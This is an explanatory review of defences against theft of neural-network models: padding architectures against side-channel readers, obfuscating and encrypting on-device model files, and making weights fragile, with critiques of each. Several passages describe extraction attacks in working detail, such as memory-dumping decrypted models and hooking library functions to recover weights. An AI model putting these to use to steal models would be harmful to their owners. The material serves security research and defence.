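Li and colleagues' tool, NeurObfuscator, works entirely in software, so an owner can use it on chips already in service. It makes eight kinds of change, several of which involve channels. A channel is one grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three, and a convolutional layer outputs one for each of its kernels.

| Change | What the tool does | Extra time in tests on a single layer |
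|---|---|---|
| Branching | Splits a layer into two or four smaller ones and joins their results | 21–49% |
| Deepening | Inserts a layer that passes its input on unchanged | 39–89% |
| Skipping | Inserts a layer of zeros and adds its output to the existing numbers | 70–130% |
| Selective fusion | Stops the compiler from merging small operations into the layer before them | 14–15% |
| Widening | Duplicates some output channels and adjusts the next layer to compensate | 4%, with a quarter more channels |
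| Kernel widening | Surrounds the kernel with zeros | 5%, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 |
| Dummy addition | Adds zeros to the layer's output | 4%, with two additions |
| Schedule modification | Cuts the same computation into blocks of a different shape | 1%, in the best trials |

Branching, deepening, skipping and selective fusion confuse the attacker about the order and number of layers. The other four make him misjudge their sizes.

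Deepening adds a layer that looks real but doesn't change the network's output. Suppose three neurons have totals of 3, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 5. The owner then inserts another layer of three neurons, each with a weight of 1 on its corresponding input and 0 on the other two. Their totals are also 3, 0 and 5, and a second ReLU doesn't change them because none is negative. This works only if applying the activation function a second time has no effect. It fails with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns 0 into 0.5 and would then turn 0.5 into 0.62.

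In the digit reader, the inserted layer would have 100 × 100 weights, of which 100 are ones and the rest zeros. It would add 10,000 multiplications to the existing 79,400, or 12.6 per cent. The attacker would read the design as 784-100-100-10, the same misreading that gave a layer error rate of 0.5 in the earlier example. In a convolutional network, the equivalent is a kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros around it, which copies each channel to itself. (The formula in the NeurObfuscator paper has the ones and zeros the wrong way round. Ahmadi and colleagues print it correctly.)

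If an owner padded every layer, the network would become far too slow, so the tool searches for a good selection. Li and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 16 random combinations of changes, keeps the better half, mixes them, makes small random alterations and repeats for about 20 rounds. Each candidate gets the score

R = E / (ε + ((T − (1 + B)T₀)/T₀)²).

E is the average error rate of the predictors when they attack the candidate, T₀ is the original running time, T is the candidate's, B is the extra time the owner allows as a fraction of T₀, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose T₀ is 100 milliseconds, B is 0.02 and ε is 0.01. A candidate that takes 102 milliseconds and causes an error rate of 1 scores 1/0.01 = 100. One that takes 112 milliseconds and causes an error rate of 1.5 scores 1.5/0.02 = 75, so the faster one ranks higher. Oddly,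 the formula also penalises candidates that finish under the budget. One that takes 92 milliseconds and causes an error rate of 1 scores 50.

Li and colleagues tested the layer sequence on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With 2 per cent more running time, the sequence the predictors recovered was 44 edits from the true one, an error rate of 44/18 = 2.44. They tested sizes on a single layer with 64 input and 128 output channels. With 2 per cent more running time for that layer, the predictor estimated 207 and 93 channels, and the relative errors added up to 143/64 + 35/128 = 2.51. This size error grew more slowly as the added time increased, from 2.05 at 1 per cent to only 3.43 at 20 per cent.

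The predictors that measured the error also guided the search. The tool had 20 rounds to find changes that increased those particular predictors' error, and the predictors had trained only on unpadded networks. The figures therefore show how badly the tool can mislead an attacker whose methods the owner knows and who doesn't expect padding.

### A padded design can be better than the original

A thief doesn't need the owner's exact design if a different one works as well. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) make this objection in *ObfuNAS* with an example from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of about 423,000 small network designs with their measured accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took a design that reaches 77.2 per cent, looked for a disguise that differs from it as much as possible, and found one that reaches 93.02 per cent when trained. An attacker who read the disguised design from the hardware would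 have the wrong design, but one that is almost 16 points more accurate than the original.

The example makes the objection look stronger than it is, because nobody would bother to hide a design that reaches only 77.2 per cent when the same collection contains designs above 93. But the same reasoning applies to good designs. Extra and wider layers give a network more capacity, which the thief trains from scratch while the owner fills it with ones and zeros. Li and colleagues had left the question open, listing the accuracy of a network trained on the disguised design as future work.

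So Zhou and colleagues choose the disguise that trains worst. If d is a possible disguise, A(d) the accuracy it reaches after training, F(d) the number of arithmetic operations it needs and τ the owner's limit, the search looks for the d with

the lowest A(d), subject to F(d) < τ.

They assume a thief who recovers the disguised design perfectly and trains it as well as the owner could. Their seven kinds of change include widening, deepening and larger kernels, and some that NeurObfuscator lacks. One of these replaces average pooling with a convolution that gives the same result. For example, the average of 4, 0, 2 and 6 is 3, and so is their sum when each is weighted by ¼. The owner sets those weights by hand, but the thief has to find them through training.

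The cheapest of the changes is a shortcut multiplied by zero. Suppose a block has two parallel branches that multiply the same input x by weights w₁ and w₂, and then adds the results:

y = w₁x + w₂x.

With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 5. The owner now runs a shortcut from the output of the first branch to the input of the second, which would make the output

y = w₁x + w₂(w₁x + x) = 2 + 3 × (2 + 1) = 11.

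The owner's version multiplies the shortcut by 0, so the second branch receives 0 × 2 + 1 = 1 and the answer stays 5. A thief who copies the design without the zero has to train the tangled formula. In the original block, y changes with each weight at a rate of x, which is 1, whatever the other weight is. In the tangled formula, the rates are x + w₂x = 4 for w₁ and x + w₁x = 3 for w₂. Each weight's effect now depends on the other, and Zhou and colleagues expect this to make training harder.

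The search was applied to designs with the best accuracy for the amount of computation they use. The table gives the accuracy of each original design and of the disguised version that trained worst.

| Collection | Original accuracy | Disguise's accuracy | Extra computation for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 (CIFAR-10) | 84.61% | 82.65% | none |
| | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% |
| | 93.67% | 92.94% | none |
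| NAS-Bench-301 (CIFAR-10) | 92.86% | 91.74% | 50% |
| | 93.81% | 92.46% | 47% |
| | 94.46% | 93.14% | 31% |
| | 94.69% | 93.68% | 20% |
| AlphaNet (ImageNet), eight networks | 77.78–80.82% | between 0.37 points lower and 0.16 higher | 12–39% |

The largest loss, 2.61 points, was for a mediocre network. The strongest design in NAS-Bench-101 lost 0.73 points, and the owners of the NAS-Bench-301 designs would need 20 to 50 per cent more computation to make the thief lose between 1 and 1.4 points. Zhou and colleagues rightly reply that a single point is a lot in the search for better designs, but it is a modest penalty for a thief who skipped the search.

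Obfuscation had almost no effect on the ImageNet networks. They already contain shortcut connections, which make large networks easier to train, and the only available change was to enlarge the networks' dimensions. The accuracy figures also come from parts of one large network that share weights, so nobody trained the obfuscated networks from scratch, as a thief would have to.

The same tests reveal little about how well NeurObfuscator works at a 2 per cent budget. Its disguises looked worse than doing nothing, because they raised the accuracy of two of the NAS-Bench-101 networks from 84.61 to 87.11 per cent and from 89.63 to 91.73 per cent, and that of all eight ImageNet networks by 0.2 to 0.6 points. But Zhou and colleagues ran the tool without two of its eight changes, selective fusion and schedule modification, and without a time limit. The disguise that reached 87.11 per cent needed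 more than five times the original computation, which no owner would accept.

For its own defence, the paper treats the shortcut multiplied by zero as having no overhead because it adds none of the arithmetic being counted, but the chip still has to move the data. The paper also does not test the defence against a thief who suspects that some shortcuts are fake and tries training the design without them, which the thief could do in a few runs.

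### Learning to remove the padding

Ahmadi and colleagues went further with NeuroUnlock, an attack that trains a network to translate padded designs back into the originals. It assumes the attacker has the padding tool, which is a fair assumption because Li and colleagues published NeurObfuscator's code. The attacker generates 2,000 random networks, pads them with the tool, runs the padded versions on the chip, and uses the usual predictor to read their layers. Each reading, paired with the original design, is one training example for the translator, which processes a layer such as "convolution, 3 channels in, 64 out, 3 × 3 kernel" much as a language translator processes a word.

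On 200 random networks that the translator had not seen, it reduced the usual predictor's average error rate against NeurObfuscator from 0.62 to 0.20. On four standard networks, including VGG-11, a plain chain of convolutions, it reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.31. These disguises were weaker than the ones Li and colleagues had reported and slowed the networks more, increasing running time by 37 per cent on average. Different networks, chips and time budgets may explain the gap, but an owner shouldn't count on a slowdown of only 2 per cent.

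Ahmadi and colleagues then proposed a randomised defence, ReDLock. It gives each layer an independent 50% chance of each of three changes (branching, skipping and deepening), makes 20 padded versions this way and keeps the one that misleads the predictor most. The padding has no regular pattern, so the translator has less to learn. The translator reduced the error rate only from 0.74 to 0.60 on the random networks and from 0.74 to 0.64 on the standard ones. Because it still removed some errors, the paper's claim that the randomness leaves nothing to learn isn't quite true. The padded networks took about twice as long to run as the originals, because ReDLock doesn't take speed into account.

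The same experiments contradict the claim that a disguise may train better than the original. Ahmadi and colleagues trained several versions of VGG-11 for 30 passes over the CIFAR-10 images. The original design reached 70 per cent accuracy and NeuroUnlock's reconstruction came within 1.4 per cent of it, but NeurObfuscator's disguise stayed near 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The likeliest explanation is the training, because 70 per cent is a poor score on CIFAR-10, and a procedure that does so poorly on the original may well fail completely on a deeper, padded version. Zhou and colleagues assumed a thief who trains as well as the owner. That seems the safer assumption for a defence, although a disguise's accuracy clearly depends on who trains it.

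In *DNN-Alias*, a later paper, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) argue against using an error rate to guide the padding. The error rate is specific to one attack, so a tool that maximises it may leave the network open to another. They prefer a property of the trace. Attacks work by telling layers apart, so DNN-Alias pads the network until its layers look alike, as measured by the standard deviation of their durations and memory traffic. Suppose three layers take 10, 10 and 40 microseconds, which gives a standard deviation of 17.3. If the owner splits the slow layer into four that take 10 each, all six layers take the same time and the standard deviation is zero.

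Real networks don't divide so neatly. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, the spread of durations fell by 32 per cent. Even so, the usual predictor's error rate on the four standard networks rose from 0.05 without padding to 1.7 when they allowed 20 per cent more running time, and to 1.96 with 60 per cent. NeuroUnlock brought it down to about 1 (the paper gives both 0.9 and 1.1), compared with 0.31 for NeurObfuscator. This is an improvement on NeurObfuscator, though they measured it with the same error rate that they criticise, and against their own attack. A copy trained on the unlocked design still came within 10 per cent of the original's accuracy.

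### Noise that an attacker can subtract

Shrivastava and Sarangi raise a more general problem. If the true volume of data in a layer is X and padding adds N, the attacker observes X + N. If N varies from run to run, he can repeat the measurement until he knows its average or minimum. If that value is a constant in the design of the chip or tool, an insider can leak it. This argument follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

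The attacker also knows what normal networks look like, so he can discard any guess that doesn't fit. Most layer sizes, for instance, are a square number times a small number, because images are usually square. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that these methods together broke every defence they considered, including NeurObfuscator, ObfuNAS and DNNCloak, which also buffers data on the chip. The attack needed at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

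This is a strong result for the setting studied, a specialised AI chip whose memory addresses the attacker can read, but I would be more careful about extending it to the others. NeurObfuscator picks its changes separately for each network and keeps them the same on every run, so repeated measurements always give the attacker X + N. To subtract N, the attacker needs another way to learn it, and it isn't clear that an insider would have a single constant to leak.

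Their own remedy, also called NeuroPlug, multiplies as well as adds. The chip compresses each layer's data before storing it, so the attacker observes CX + N, where C depends on how well that data compresses. Suppose he observes 1,200 kilobytes and has learned that N is 200. Without compression, X would have to be 1,000. But the data in known networks shrinks by a factor of 1.5 to 40, so X could be between 1,500 and 40,000. For VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG-11, Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate that compression raises the number of designs an attacker must consider from about 10²⁶ to 10⁷⁰. In simulation their chip ran 15 per cent faster than one with DNNCloak, because compressed data takes less time to move. NeuroPlug needs new circuits, so it can protect only future chips.

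Another hardware defence, oblivious RAM, shuffles and encrypts memory accesses so that the pattern of addresses reveals nothing. According to *SparseLock* (2023), it needs at least log N accesses for every real one, where N is the number of addresses, or about 20 for a million addresses. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a tenfold slowdown in practice. DNNCloak uses a substitute with less overhead that swaps each address for another, but simple shuffling like this doesn't change how often the chip reads each item, which attackers can count.

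### When is a design worth hiding?

A stolen design helps a thief only if it beats the designs he can get for free. It should therefore be compared with the best public design that needs the same amount of computation, just as stolen weights are compared with the query-only baseline. If the owner's design reaches 95 per cent accuracy and the best public one reaches 94, the secret is worth one point. The disguise protects all of that advantage if the design the thief reads from the hardware trains to only 94 per cent. Error rates, layer similarity and counts of remaining candidates don't measure this advantage. The retrained accuracy that Zhou and colleagues use comes closest, but they compare it with the owner's accuracy instead of a public design's.

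By this standard, many owners have no design worth hiding. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the most downloaded transformers share a small set of layer counts and head counts, so padding one of them would hide only which common design the owner picked. A company that has run a long automated search for its design has more to protect. Zhou and colleagues mention one common search that covers about 10¹⁸ candidates, and a thief who reads the winning design from a chip gets it without running the search, though he still needs data and computing time to train it.

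Some attackers want the design only to prepare inputs that fool the owner's network. Ahmadi and colleagues measured how often such inputs fooled VGG-11 when prepared on different substitutes. The success rate was 98 per cent with a substitute that had the true design, 0.3 per cent with one that had NeurObfuscator's disguised design, and 52 per cent on average after NeuroUnlock had removed the padding. Among public networks, ResNet-34 gave 88 per cent, Inception-V3 48 and GoogLeNet 14. Ahmadi and colleagues see this as support for hiding the design, since the attacker wouldn't know which public network to choose. But he could prepare inputs on all three, try them on the target and keep the ones that work. Hiding the design would then lower his success rate from 98 per cent to 88, a small benefit for a network that runs slower.

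Padding also works only if the attacker can't open the model file, where a layer of ones and zeros is easy to spot. (Some phone apps add layers to the file itself to confuse the tools that unpack it.) Padding can therefore protect only networks in the cloud and on devices with encrypted memory. Shrivastava and Sarangi consider small networks the main targets there, because a language model has so many possible designs that reconstructing one from memory traffic would be very hard. The power readings in *Energon* suggest that an attacker can sometimes recognise a known model without reconstructing it.

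When the design leaks through sensors that any customer can read, blocking access to them is simpler than adding layers to the network. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that chip makers let only administrators read the power and temperature sensors. When they reported their attack to Nvidia, the company replied that customers with sensitive workloads should turn off this reporting, and that it was still deciding how much of it to expose.

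## Can the model file inside an app be made unreadable?

Someone who has the phone can unpack the app and open the model file, without having to guess the network's design from power readings. The model's owner can disguise the file well enough that standard tools can't read it. The disguise is much weaker once the app runs, because the phone must then carry out the real computation. It also doesn't stop a thief from using the model without reading it.

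### How many models lie open

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. A scanner looked for the names of machine-learning libraries and model files, then measured how random each file's bytes were, because encrypted data looks random. It found 1,468 apps that carried their own models, and 866 of them (59 per cent) encrypted those models. On Google Play the share was only 26 per cent.

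The newest count covers the models that Apple builds into its own operating systems, not apps from a store. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, gathered 1,137 model files from system images and devices and found readable weights in 368 of them, or 32 per cent. The test for compiled files was loose because it accepted blocks of data whose sampled values were all the same. A stricter version cuts the number of readable weight blocks from 281 to 238 and their total size from 370 megabytes to 177. The test also missed compiled files that store all their weights as shorter, rounded numbers, which are just as easy to interpret, so 368 is too low in that respect. The scanner detected no encryption in any of the files.

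Encryption protects a model file only until the app decrypts it to run it. Sun and colleagues picked 29 apps with encrypted models, favouring popular models and a variety of frameworks, searched each app's memory while it ran, and recovered models from 18. In 12 cases the decrypted model was still in memory that the app had already released. Because suppliers license the same model to many customers, the 18 leaks affected 347 apps. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that searching memory worked even through three layers of encryption, and that some developers had shipped the key inside the app.

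Extracting models from memory is less reliable than these figures suggest. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that the same approach failed for nearly half of the encrypted models in a trial on several other apps. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption code, so the memory that should have held the model was empty. Other models came out without a description of the inputs they expected.

### A file that only one library can read

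Obfuscation is meant to keep the file disguised even after the app has loaded it. A .tflite file for the digit reader would list two layers, each with a label such as "fully connected", the shape of its output and a table of weights. A software library inside the app reads each label and runs the matching code. ModelObfuscator, a tool by Zhou and colleagues, uses five techniques to change the file and build a customised library to go with it.

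Renaming replaces each layer's label with a random string. In the paper's example, a convolution becomes "Tozwyu". Two layers of the same type get different names, so the file doesn't show that they are alike. For each layer, the tool copies the library's code, gives the copy the new name and recompiles the library.

Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the file and into that compiled code. A layer normally computes Y = σ(WᵀX + b), where X is its input, W its weights, b its biases and σ its activation function. The file now records only Y = g(X), without specifying what g does. The files for the ten models that Zhou and colleagues tested shrank to a few kilobytes each.

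Neural structure obfuscation writes false output shapes into the model file. The tool can make them random or set them all to the largest in the network, which would turn the digit reader's 784-100-10 into 784-784-784. The customised library ignores these entries.

Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers, and extra layer injection adds false layers. These additions only have to appear in the file, whereas the padding described in the last section had to run on the chip to mislead anyone watching it. The library ignores the false connections, and the false layers add almost no computation.

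Zhou and colleagues then tried five ways of reading ten models: three programs that convert a model to another format, a tool that extracts layers and weights from the file's raw data, and an attack that looks for a similar public model. Without obfuscation, the converters succeeded on 10, 9 and 9 models, the extraction tool on all 10, and the search for a similar model on 8. With all five obfuscation techniques combined, every method failed on every model. Any single technique stopped the converters and the extraction tool, which are brittle and fail on labels they don't recognise. Hiding the weights reduced the search's successes from 8 to 2, and the other techniques had no effect on it when used alone.

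The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. With 20 false connections and 20 false layers, they took about 1 per cent longer to run on average and used 20 per cent more working memory (74.8 megabytes instead of 62.2). The library grows because every renamed layer needs its own copy of the code. Although the model file shrinks, the total size still increased by between 3.2 and 59.8 megabytes, which is a lot for a phone app.

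The 1 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ModelObfuscator raised the average time for six networks for small photographs from 209 to 335 milliseconds, or 61 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both teams used workstations, not phones.

### Watching the model run

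A random name hides what a layer does, but the library still has to use that name to find the right code, so an attacker can follow it too. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as ModelObfuscator, describes an attack based on this principle called DLModelExplorer.

The attack reads the random names from the file, feeds the model made-up inputs and notes which function runs for each name. It then inserts code into each function to save the weights as they load. The framework is open source and loads weights in the same way for every kind of layer, so the attacker doesn't have to understand the rest of the compiled code. To find false layers, the attack modifies each function and checks whether later results change. It works out each layer's real type from its inputs, outputs and weights. The false shapes and connections are even easier to remove, because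 the framework has an official function that returns the true shapes, and an attacker can delete connections one by one to see which matter.

DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights and correctly classified 99.89 per cent of the disguised layers. The attacker needs control of a phone, which can be their own.

A developer can also ship an app without a model file. Huang and colleagues describe CustomDLCoder, which turns the network into ordinary C or C++ code to be compiled into the app. This removes the file that scanners look for, but researchers have built decompilers that turn compiled networks back into models. One of these, REDLC, produces models that a thief can train further.

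DynaMO defends against attackers who watch the program as it runs. It scales the weights of one layer and reverses the effect in a later layer, so the values in between are never the true ones. For example, a hidden neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 1 that receives the inputs 3 and 2 has a total of 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. The next layer multiplies this by 4, which gives 20. The owner can multiply the neuron's weights and bias by 0.2, making them 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2, and divide the next weight by 0.2, making it 20. The total becomes 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, and the result is still 1 × 20 = 20. Someone watching sees 0.4 and −0.2, and the program never restores the 2 and −1. Huang and colleagues report that this reduced the share of weights DLModelExplorer extracted from 98.76 to 52.52 per cent and increased memory use by 28.1 per cent.

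I think the extraction rate makes the defence look better than it is, because it counts how many of the original numbers the attacker recovers, and he doesn't need those. If he copies 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 20, he has a network that gives the same answers as the owner's. He can also fine-tune it, though the odd scales might make training less smooth.

### Tying the weights to a user's key

Song and colleagues try to close this gap with KeyObf, which leaves part of the correction out of the app. In the example above, the next layer had to multiply by 1/0.2 = 5 to undo the scaling. KeyObf splits that 5 into two factors, say 0.2 and 25. It builds the 0.2 into the model and encrypts the 25 in a separate file called a credential. Each customer gets the same model, a personal key and a credential that only this key can open. Without the credential, the neuron's signal is 25 times too small. KeyObf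 can give every channel its own secret factor, so that the errors don't scale the whole layer by the same amount.

The method also uses ModelObfuscator's techniques of renaming, false shapes, false layers and moving weights into code. Song and colleagues tested it on the CIFAR-100 photographs, with ten scaled positions per network.

| Network | Accuracy, original → protected | Inference time (ms) | Extra time |
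|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 70.80% → 70.79% | 124.85 → 195.85 | 57% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.29% → 74.29% | 309.61 → 375.25 | 21% |
| ResNet20 | 68.83% → 68.77% | 118.66 → 243.33 | 105% |
| ResNet32 | 70.14% → 70.15% | 174.32 → 380.98 | 119% |
| ResNet44 | 71.66% → 71.62% | 230.80 → 519.68 | 125% |
| ResNet56 | 72.61% → 72.63% | 293.66 → 632.77 | 115% |
| Average | 71.39% → 71.38% | 208.65 → 391.31 | 88% |

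The scheme leaves accuracy essentially unchanged, but it doubles the running time of the ResNets, so the paper's description of it as lightweight is hard to accept. Almost none of the delay comes from the key, since the same scheme without the secret factors took 390.01 milliseconds on average and adding them took only 1.3 milliseconds more.

DLModelExplorer extracted 48.9 per cent of the weights, about the same as from DynaMO (51.6 per cent in this test). The key helps when an attacker disables the key check. The model then gives useless answers, whereas it would work normally if it had been protected without the secret factors.

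An attacker could still try to guess the factors. Song and colleagues simulated this on ResNet56 with 100 labelled images and up to 2,000 guesses, counting an attack as successful if it restored 90 per cent of the original accuracy. With one secret factor for the whole network, a simple grid of 53 guesses succeeded every time. An automated search succeeded in all three trials with ten factors, in one of three with 22, and in none with 44 or more. With 352 factors, one for every channel, the recovered accuracy was 1.9 per cent.

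That search is a weak test. Someone who has the phone can make far more than 2,000 guesses. If they have also rebuilt the network from the phone's memory, they can train the 352 factors like ordinary weights. Training uses much more information than the search, which uses only a score for each guess. Song and colleagues didn't try training them.

The larger weakness is that a paying customer could leak the factors. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users keep their keys secret and study the model only passively. But the app has to decrypt the factors before it can use them, so a customer with a tool like DLModelExplorer could read them from memory. The factors are the same for every customer and only their encryption differs, so one customer who publishes them unlocks every copy. Song and colleagues leave protecting the factors on the device to future work.

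### One cracked phone exposes the rest

Identical copies of a model create a security risk even when nobody wants to steal it. An attacker can open the model on their own phone and use it to design inputs that cause errors in the same model on other phones. Agyemang and colleagues found an example in Apple's filter for text messages in Indian English. Inserting invisible characters changed the classification of 13 of 20 messages, with identical results on three copies of the model from different Apple systems.

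*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviews 71 studies from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers dealt with doctored inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defences were against theft.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, propose giving every user a different model. Their tool, VeilNN, starts from one trained network and varies both its weights and its layers:

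- It injects groups of neurons whose effects cancel. For example, two added neurons that always produce the same value v could feed the next layer with weights 3 and −3, which adds 3v − 3v = 0.
- It shifts the weights by small random amounts that differ for each device. To do this it factors each weight table into three, the middle one being a list of strengths, and changes each strength slightly.
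- It splits layers, so that a layer of 100 neurons might become parallel layers of 60 and 40 whose outputs it joins again.
- It injects layers in groups whose combined output equals their input.
- It fuses unrelated layers into one by placing their weight tables side by side, with zeros filling the gaps.

Splitting, injecting and fusing layers don't change the network's output, but shifting the weights does. At VeilNN's recommended strength, accuracy fell by 3.29 per cent on average. Averaged over five kinds of attack, 49.19 per cent of the doctored inputs prepared on one device failed on others, so about half still worked. Retraining a separate network for each device was somewhat less effective, with 30 to 44 per cent failing, compared with 35 to 57 per cent for VeilNN in the same test.

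The original network remains the weak point, because inputs prepared using it fooled 80 per cent of the devices. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could reconstruct the original by comparing several users' copies, since random shifts tend to average out. They vary the layers to make this harder, but their main tests cover only attackers who have a single copy or the original.

VeilNN is a poor defence against copying because a thief can still sell his own copy, which works almost as well as everyone else's. At most, the variations between copies might help the owner trace whose copy leaked.

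### Using the model without reading it

A thief can copy the disguised file and its customised library into his own app and call them as the original app does, without knowing what "Tozwyu" means. ModelObfuscator's library comes with ordinary programming interfaces. Sun and colleagues make the same point about a framework that compiles models into program code, which is hard to read but easy to reuse. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps along with the surrounding code they need, and that got 82.73 per cent of them to run.

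A thief's remaining obstacle is learning how to use the model. Nayan and colleagues note that he must work out what the inputs and outputs mean, and that some apps require a login before starting the model. THEMIS shows that he can learn much of this by recording the app's calls to its model.

Some designs try to bind the model to its app. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which derives a key from the app's signature so that the model gives bad answers in any other app. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about 449 milliseconds to start-up. But the code that derives the key is in the app, where a thief can study and change it. An owner can avoid this by keeping part of the weights in protected hardware.

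A thief who can't move the model to another app can still send it inputs and train a copy on its outputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ModelObfuscator doesn't prevent this. In their tests, an obfuscated version of LeNet, a small network for reading digits, processed 1,000 inputs in 1.6 seconds. At that speed it would label a million images in about 27 minutes.

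## Can weights be made so fragile that an altered copy stops working?

A thief who takes a model out of an app and wants to sell it as his own has a reason to change the weights, because the owner could prove the theft by comparing an unchanged copy with the original. Neural networks usually tolerate small changes to their weights, but MimosaNet, by Szentannai and colleagues, removes that tolerance. The owner rewrites the network so that it gives the same answers as before, but almost any change to the new weights ruins it.

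The rewriting makes a network fragile, but a thief can reverse it by sorting the neurons. The model may also stop working for rightful users if they round its weights to save space. Researchers have since used similar rewrites to stop people from merging or fine-tuning published models, but there are known ways to undo most of those too.

### Splitting a neuron

Suppose a hidden neuron has output h and feeds the next layer through a weight of 5, so it contributes 5h. The owner replaces it with two neurons that each output 0.5h, and gives them outgoing weights of 1,000,000 and −999,990. Together they contribute 0.5h × 10 = 5h, the same as before. Raising the first weight by 0.001 per cent, to 1,000,010, changes the contribution to 0.5h × 20 = 10h, twice what it should be. The same percentage change to the original weight of 5 would have made no visible difference.

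The split can be uneven, since αh + (1 − α)h = h for any α between 0 and 1. With ReLU, the owner can make a neuron that outputs αh by multiplying the original's incoming weights and bias by α, as DynaMO does. The new neuron switches on for exactly the same inputs as the original.

Szentannai and colleagues find the outgoing weights by solving a set of linear equations, written Ap = c. A lists the incoming weights and biases of the new neurons, p holds the unknown outgoing weights, and c holds the totals that the original network produced. There is one equation for each input and one for the bias. For example, take a neuron with incoming weights 6 and −1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 5. Multiplying along each path gives totals of 30, −5 and 5. If the owner splits it with α = 0.25, the new outgoing weights p and q must satisfy

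1.5p + 4.5q = 30
−0.25p − 0.75q = −5
0.25p + 0.75q = 5.

All three equations reduce to p + 3q = 20, so the owner can choose one weight freely. If he sets q to −1,000,000, p must be 3,000,020.

Szentannai and colleagues state that a solution generally requires the layer to have at least one more neuron than it has inputs. The digit reader would then need 785 hidden neurons instead of 100. The condition is unnecessary when all the new neurons come from splitting old ones, because giving both halves the old outgoing weight is always a solution. Their own test network doesn't meet the condition.

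In a first trial, they added two split neurons to a tiny network with two inputs and two outputs, then randomly changed its weights by about 1 per cent. For one fixed input, the variances of the two outputs were 6.1 and 8.4 in the original network, and 476 and 768 in the network with the added neurons.

The second ingredient is pairs of "deceptive neurons", which have the same incoming weights and bias but contributions that cancel, like those VeilNN adds. If someone changes either neuron, the cancellation fails and a large false signal enters the next layer. An obvious pair would be easy to find, so the owner also splits the deceptive neurons to spread the cancellation over several neurons.

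### The tests on handwritten digits

The main test used a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, which labelled 98.4 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly. Szentannai and colleagues made versions with 9, 18, 36 and 72 extra neurons, spread evenly over the hidden layers. A third of the added neurons came from splitting and the rest were deceptive. By my count, the smallest version has about 10 per cent more weights than the original, and the largest about 85 per cent more.

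They then imitated a thief who disguises his copy by adding random noise in proportion to each weight. With 5 per cent noise, the original network lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. With less than 1 per cent noise, the rewritten versions fell to about 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. Their accuracy began to drop at a noise level of about 10⁻⁷. The paper's text gives this figure as a ratio, but the graph's caption gives it as a percentage, which would be a hundred times smaller.

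Further training had a similar effect. With three training methods, and with both correct and random labels, the network kept its accuracy only while its weights stayed within an average distance of about 10⁻⁷ of their starting values.

In the last test, distillation, they fed a million random inputs to each rewritten network and trained small networks with one hidden layer to imitate what its hidden layers computed. The table gives the best accuracy they reached.

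| Extra neurons in the protected network | Imitator with 32 hidden neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 64% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| 18 | 12% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 36 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| 72 | 11% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The test by Szentannai and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the method also resists distillation. The deceptive neurons have activations as large as those of the real ones, which makes the hidden layers hard to imitate. But a thief can train on the final answers instead. Those are the same as the original network's for every input, so he learns as much from the protected network as from the unprotected one. The table also has no row for an unprotected network, which would show how well these imitators do without deceptive neurons.

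An exact copy also works perfectly, so a thief who only wants to use the model, or who doesn't expect the owner to check, can leave the weights unchanged.

### What rounding does to rightful users

The reported threshold is close to the precision limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. Single precision, the usual four-byte format, rounds each number with a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the threshold is 10⁻⁷ as a ratio, a rewritten network has almost no margin in this format. If it is 10⁻⁷ per cent, the rounding error from storing the weights in single precision would exceed it, and users would need double precision, which takes twice the memory.

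Shorter formats cause larger rounding errors. The two-byte bfloat16 format, which is common in AI chips, can only represent multiples of 4,096 for numbers near a million. It would round 1,000,000 to 999,424 and −999,990 to −999,424, so the two neurons would cancel completely and the contribution of 5h would disappear. The other common two-byte format stops at 65,504, so it can't store these weights. In a simple one-byte format with 127 steps on each side of zero, the step size would be about 7,900, and every ordinary weight feeding the same neuron would become zero.

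Many phone apps use such formats to make models smaller and faster, so this is a serious drawback for the devices MimosaNet is meant for. Szentannai and colleagues don't report a test with rounded weights. The only drawback they mention is the extra computation for the added neurons, which they consider minor.

### Finding the planted neurons

The security argument rests on how many combinations a thief would have to try. With one deceptive pair in a layer of 44 neurons, there are 946 possible pairs, which a computer can check instantly. If the owner splits the deceptive neurons further, the thief must find a larger group that cancels out. There are about two trillion possible groups of 22, and he doesn't know the group's size. Szentannai and colleagues concede that he can easily see which neurons were split from the same original, because those neurons share a bias. But they argue that telling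 the real neurons from the fakes within such a group would take impractically long.

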